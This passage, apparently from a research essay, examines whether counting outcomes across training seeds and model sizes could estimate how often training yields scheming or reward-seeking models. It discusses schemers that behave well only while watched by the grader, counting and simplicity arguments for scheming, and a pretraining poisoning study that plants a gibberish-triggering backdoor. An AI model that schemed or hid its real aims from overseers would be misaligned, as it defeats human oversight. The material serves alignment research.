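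A high score also wouldn't identify a schemer. Højmark and colleagues deliberately don't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake (a reward-seeker) from one that wants it as a means to something else (a schemer), because both follow the grader while they think it is watching. The count would therefore give the combined share of seeds that produce either kind. Separating them would probably require looking inside the models, or finding a situation where the model believes pleasing the grader no longer helps it.

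### Arguments about how common schemers would be

Without counts, people have argued from first principles. Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming sets out the counting argument. A model that does well in training because it shares its designers' aims needs a fairly specific set of aims. A schemer can have almost any long-run aim, since almost all of them give it a reason to do well in training and gain influence later. Many more possible schemers than aligned models would therefore do well in training, so training will probably produce a schemer unless something else favours aligned models.

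Carlsmith also argues from simplicity that a schemer can have a very simple aim. If the prior halves with each extra bit needed to describe a network's aim, an aim that is ten bits shorter has about 1,000 times the prior probability. However, a schemer needs extra reasoning to work out that it should behave well for now. Redwood Research suggests that this reasoning might disappear if training never requires it, leaving a model that simply aims to do well in training.

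Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same kind of counting would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new data than succeed, yet trained networks usually succeed, as those of Mingard and colleagues did. Counting possibilities isn't useful unless we know how much weight each one has.

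This is a good objection to the counting argument, but it doesn't show that schemers are rare, because the probability weights could favour them. A seed count would measure those weights directly, at least for one training recipe. If 3 of 100 runs produced schemers, the odds would be about 3 to 97, however many aims a schemer could have. Comparing the schemers' aims would also test the reasoning behind the argument. If schemers are common because so many aims lead to scheming, schemers from different seeds should have different aims. If ten schemers all had the same aim, that would suggest some feature of the training favours it.

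Researchers could test the simplicity argument by comparing seed counts from several training recipes that differ only in how complicated the intended aim is. If each extra bit halves the prior, making the intended aim one bit longer should double the odds of a given simple alternative relative to it. They could run this test now on small agents, as long as both aims earned exactly the same reward. Otherwise the difference in reward would compound over the run and hide the effect of simplicity.

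Mallen and Shlegeris make fewer claims about which aims are likely. Their behavioral selection model is a causal graph of what leads a cognitive pattern to gain influence through training and deployment. Reward-seeking, scheming and a collection of context-specific habits can all do well in that graph, so their relative likelihood depends on the prior. Counting how often each pattern appears across seeds could help estimate that prior. But the prior is how common each pattern is before reinforcement learning starts, and a count taken at the end already includes the effects of selection.

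Counts at both the start and end of training would be more useful. Starting rates and reward advantages predict the average run, and the spread between seeds shows how much random sampling makes runs vary. The two Olmo 7B runs that framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of trials suggest that this variation could be large, even from identical starting weights.

Selection might also work against schemers. In a footnote, Geodesic points out that a schemer sometimes acts on its real aims, so it will do slightly worse in training than a model that is honestly trying. Suppose this lowers its reward by an average of 0.01 per attempt. Under the multiplicative rule with η = 0.5, the odds of scheming fall by a factor of e^0.005 per update, or about 148 over 1,000 updates. A model that starts with 100-to-1 odds in favour of scheming would end up scheming on about 40% of attempts. A schemer that never acted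 on its real aims during training would lose no reward, and how often the model schemed would depend on the prior and on sampling luck.

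## Whether frequencies change with model size

Nobody can train a frontier model a hundred times to see how many runs produce a schemer, so an estimate would have to come from smaller models. It would be useful only if the share of seeds that produce a given mechanism changes predictably with model size, as it does on some toy tasks.

### Hundreds of seeds at every size

The most direct evidence comes from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, revised February 2026). In one task, the researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with the answer written backwards and markers showing which digits line up, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 seeds at each model size, varying the width from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer and, separately, the depth from 1 to 12 layers.

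At many sizes the networks fell into two clusters, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly failed, although all had trained until they stopped improving on the training lengths. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the longer sums exactly right. The share of successful runs rose gradually with width and depth, apart from a jump between two and three layers. The smallest networks never succeeded. Highly successful runs first appeared at two heads or at three layers, which the researchers call the minimum capacity for the task. Even well above that size, most runs could still fail.

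Plots of ability against model size usually have one run per size, so they can show a sudden jump even when the share of successful runs rises smoothly. Suppose the true shares at five successive sizes are 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. If many researchers each trained one network per size, about 61% of their plots would show a single jump from failure to success, at a size that depends on luck. Another 38% would show a success followed by a failure at a larger size.

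Some researchers argue that sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing accuracy with the model's loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, a measure that changes smoothly as a network improves, and found that the runs still formed two clusters.

A larger network is sometimes less likely to succeed. In a second task, networks were trained to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60, with 250 seeds per size. As four-layer networks got wider, their average accuracy fell and then rose. The fall came entirely from a drop in the share of runs that succeeded, since the accuracy of the successful runs rose with width throughout. A researcher who had measured only the narrower networks could have concluded that wide ones would almost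 never learn to count.

### Retraining part of a pretrained model

Training hundreds of language models from scratch would take too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output head with random values, and continued training the whole network. The training text mixed news articles with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing among the four options gives 25% accuracy.

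With 5% exam questions in the mix, most of the 80 runs of the smaller model scored close to 0%. With 10%, the runs split into two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above 25%. All runs of the larger model reached that level with only 10% exam questions, though its runs also split at lower percentages. A larger model seems to need a smaller share of exam questions before every seed succeeds.

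A score near 0% is far worse than guessing and means the model didn't answer in the multiple-choice format, so the clusters mostly separate runs that relearned the format from runs that didn't. The 1.5B runs also made five passes through the data, compared with two for the 0.5B runs, so some of the larger model's advantage could come from the extra training.

The 80 runs at each size also share one set of pretrained weights, apart from the replaced parts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from other differences between the two pretrained models.

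### Larger models that agree more

The evidence from whole pretraining runs comes from the Pythia models that van der Wal and colleagues trained with ten seeds per size. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether each model could continue a repeated sequence. A model that has seen the numbers up to 9, and then the same sequence again up to 8, should predict 9. Some of the smallest models never learned this, but all ten models did at each of two larger sizes, 160 million and 410 million weights. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

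Ten successes out of ten are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, and the main experiments tested each ability on a single prompt. Still, if small models learn the same thing more slowly, some of their failures at the end of training are runs that would have succeeded with more training, and the share of successful seeds depends on learning speed as well as any preference between mechanisms.

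Baherwani and colleagues also found that an ability tended to appear when several attention heads learned to attend to the right earlier words. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint where the ability first appeared into the previous checkpoint recovered most of the improvement. They suspect that each head has a more or less independent chance of learning a useful pattern, so a larger model, which has more heads, is more likely to learn one.

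*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, by Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, compares the Pythia models' predictions instead of their abilities. It uses five seeds at each of the five sizes and measures the disagreement between two models p and q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) × log(p(s) / q(s))

where the sum runs over every possible next token s. If one model gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and another gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Averaged over 4,662 tokens of text, the disagreement went through four phases.

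| Training steps | Disagreement between seeds | The models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 | Hardly changes | Nearly equal probability for every token |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Match word frequencies and ignore context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Begin to use context, differently in each run |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly, faster in larger models | Use context increasingly well |

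The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started. The larger ones converged late in training, as we would expect if every run were coming to rely on the same way of predicting text.

However, seeds agreed more closely on common words and function words such as "the" than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens they ended up further apart than at the start. An average over ordinary text can also hide the disagreements that matter for seed shares. If two models diverge by a full nat in one context out of a thousand and agree everywhere else, their average divergence is only 0.001 nats. The 100 BERT models, for example, agreed closely on MNLI but not on the word-overlap traps.

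### A larger BERT that varied more

One fine-tuning experiment shows the opposite trend. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. BERT-large has about three times as many weights as BERT-base.

A finite test set makes equally good networks score differently, so Jordan estimates how much of the spread would remain on an unlimited one. With n test examples, the estimate is

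variance of true error = n/(n − 1) × [variance of test error − (1/n²) × Σ vᵢ]

where vᵢ is the variance across runs of whether a network gets example i wrong. The sum gives the variance we would see if the networks' mistakes on different examples were independent. Anything above that means some networks are better than others.

| Standard deviation across 1,000 runs | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
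| Error on the test set | 0.80 points | 2.24 points |
| Estimated true error | 0.21 points | 2.08 points |

Test-set noise is about 0.8 points for both models, so nearly all of the extra spread in BERT-large comes from real differences between runs. The standard deviation of its true error is ten times that of BERT-base, and accuracy among the BERT-large runs could differ by more than 15 points. Re-running the fine-tuning and keeping the best model helps with BERT-large, but the top 15% of BERT-base runs on the validation data beat the average on the test data by only 0.09 points.

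This is strong evidence that a larger model can vary more, but weaker evidence that size is the reason. Jordan classes BERT-large as pathologically unstable, and earlier work he cites suggests stabilising it with a gradual increase in the learning rate, longer training in smaller steps, and a correction to the Adam optimiser. The same training recipe may suit the smaller model better. Also, the experiment measures accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the runs differ in mechanism or whether some of them just learned the task badly.

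Fine-tuning may also vary less after longer pretraining. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a forum post, infers this from a few comparisons, including Juneja and colleagues' finding that runs split into groups for BERT but not for RoBERTa. The largest language models see most of their text only once and stop far from convergence, so the post predicts that different fine-tuning seeds will give them different mechanisms. It also predicts that, of two models with the same loss, the smaller one trained on more text will be more consistent. If so, variation depends on the amount of pretraining relative to model size, and two equally large models could vary by different amounts. The post proposes these as hypotheses to test, and its evidence comes from much smaller models.

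### Extending the trend to a larger model

Suppose a researcher can train only the three smallest of the five sizes in the earlier example, each twice as large as the one before. The shares of successful runs are 10%, 25% and 50%, so the odds of success are 1 to 9, 1 to 3 and 1 to 1. Each doubling of size triples the odds, which adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the log-odds. Extending this trend gives odds of 3 to 1 and 9 to 1 at the next two sizes, or shares of 75% and 90%.

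That looks precise, but the shares are themselves estimates. If they come from 20 runs per size, the counts are 2, 5 and 10. Fitting a straight line to the log-odds by logistic regression gives these 95% intervals:

| Size | Predicted share | With 20 runs per size | With 200 runs per size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling beyond the data | 75% | 40% to 93% | 65% to 83% |
| Two doublings beyond | 90% | 48% to 99% | 81% to 95% |

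With 20 runs per size, the researcher can't rule out that the next larger model will do worse than the last one measured. The uncertainty grows with the gap in size, and frontier models are much larger than the models measured. After a thousandfold increase in size, or about ten doublings, the interval for the share of runs that still fail extends from three in a billion to about 9%.

Even these intervals assume that the log-odds follow a straight line. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, give a reason to expect a different curve. Their networks had to find which few of many input bits determine a label, when no smaller group of those bits gives any clue. Across 50 trials for each combination of network width and amount of data, the share of successful runs rose with both. They argue that width acts as a parallel search, because a wider network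 is more likely to include neurons whose starting weights make the right bits easier to find.

In the simplest version of this idea, a run fails only if every neuron is unlucky. Doubling the width then squares the share of runs that fail:

1 − p(2w) = (1 − p(w))²

where p(w) is the share that succeed at width w. If we fix the middle share at 25%, this rule gives 13%, 25% and 44% for the three measured sizes. Counts of 2, 5 and 10 out of 20 can't distinguish that from the log-odds line. The predictions for the next two sizes, 68% and 90%, are also close to those of the line. But four doublings beyond the data, the line says that 1.2% of runs will still fail, and the search rule says 0.01%. Someone who wants to know how often a very large model will fail to learn the common mechanism would get answers about 120 times apart from two curves that fit the data equally well.

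Extrapolation from small models fails when they can't represent the mechanism. In the counting task, every one-layer network failed on the longer sequences, however wide it was, even though all of them were nearly perfect at the training lengths. With 250 failures in 250 runs, the 95% upper bound on the share of successes is 1.2%. With two layers and eight heads, about 75% of runs succeeded, which could not have been predicted from the one-layer counts. A share of 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, so a line through such points has no definite slope, and more one-layer runs would only lower the upper bound.

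Training a model too small for the reasoning that scheming requires will produce no schemers under any seed, whether the share among much larger models is 0.1% or 90%. Seed frequencies from such small models therefore can't be used to estimate how common scheming is in larger ones. Reward-seeking has a similar problem, since a model has to be able to work out what its grader rewards.

### Repeated runs near the frontier

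Frontier developers don't seem to have published any set of repeated full-scale pretraining runs, and the cost alone could explain why. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. Repeating those runs 20 times would have cost $10 billion, twice the total. Much of the remaining money paid for smaller experiments, including what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", which prepare for a final run. Developers may therefore know a good deal about how results change with model size, but such runs are probably more useful to them for comparing settings than for repeating one setting with many seeds.

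The largest public sets of repeated runs use models far smaller than those at the frontier. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights, changing only the starting weights. After 210 billion tokens, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.12 points on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion with about 10,000 questions, and about 2 points on a test with 100 questions. These spreads are much smaller than those among the 1.3-billion-weight models in *Physics of Language Models*. The two experiments used different data, training lengths and test formats, so model size may not explain the difference.

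All of Madaan and colleagues' 7B models were still close to guessing on the standard version of MMLU when training stopped. A 13B model trained for longer suddenly improved at about 800 billion tokens. The ten seeds agreed because none had learned the format yet, so their agreement doesn't show how seeds differ once the ability appears.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares three seeds per method at 3 billion weights. The average benchmark scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, differed by 1.6 points. That difference was enough to change the conclusion about training first on artificial bracket-like sequences, which lowered the BLiMP score by 0.3 points with one seed and raised it by 0.9 with another. The gain in the average benchmark score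 was nearly the same with all three seeds.

Stable benchmark scores are also weak evidence that models will behave alike on unfamiliar inputs. When Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers, the estimated true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Large language models could likewise have similar benchmark scores and still differ in the behaviours that seed counts are meant to measure.

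Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested a specific hidden behaviour across model sizes. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, using three seeds for each combination of settings. They added documents in which a trigger phrase is followed by gibberish, to see whether the models would learn to write gibberish after the phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked at every size with 250, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

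Here the result did carry over from small models to ones about 20 times larger. But the training data taught the behaviour directly, so training did not select among mechanisms that fit the data equally well.

### Learning a skill and choosing between solutions

Most of the regular trends with size concern whether a network learns a skill at all. A larger network has more room and more chances to find the solution, so it makes sense that it fails less often. When two solutions both work, a larger network may find either one more easily, so there is less reason to expect a steady trend in how often networks learn one rather than the other.

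Zhao and colleagues trained 80 seeds per setting on a version of the grammar task in which 90% of the sentences to copy favoured the hierarchical rule over the linear one. Three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy in choosing the right auxiliary, which suggests that few of them had learned either rule properly. At six layers, most seeds scored 100% and some scored 0%. The extra layers made individual networks more consistent but divided the seeds between the two rules. In the experiments of Murty and colleagues, the share of seeds that reached the hierarchical rule was highest at intermediate depths.

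Each model size has to count as a separate architecture with its own prior over mechanisms, so using frequencies from small networks to estimate a larger network's prior requires an assumption about how the prior changes with size. Choosing between an intended goal and a stand-in that earns the same reward resembles choosing between two grammar rules more than it resembles learning to add. Counts from small models are therefore a doubtful guide to the goals of frontier models, even where counts of skills follow a clear trend with size.

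Researchers could test how far such predictions hold before relying on them. They would measure how often a mechanism appears across seeds at several small sizes, publish a forecast for the largest size they can train repeatedly, and then train models of that size. The forecast must be precise enough that the results could contradict it. In the worked example, 20 runs per size give a range of 40% to 93% for the next size, which almost any result would fit, while 200 runs per size narrow the range to between 65% and 83%.
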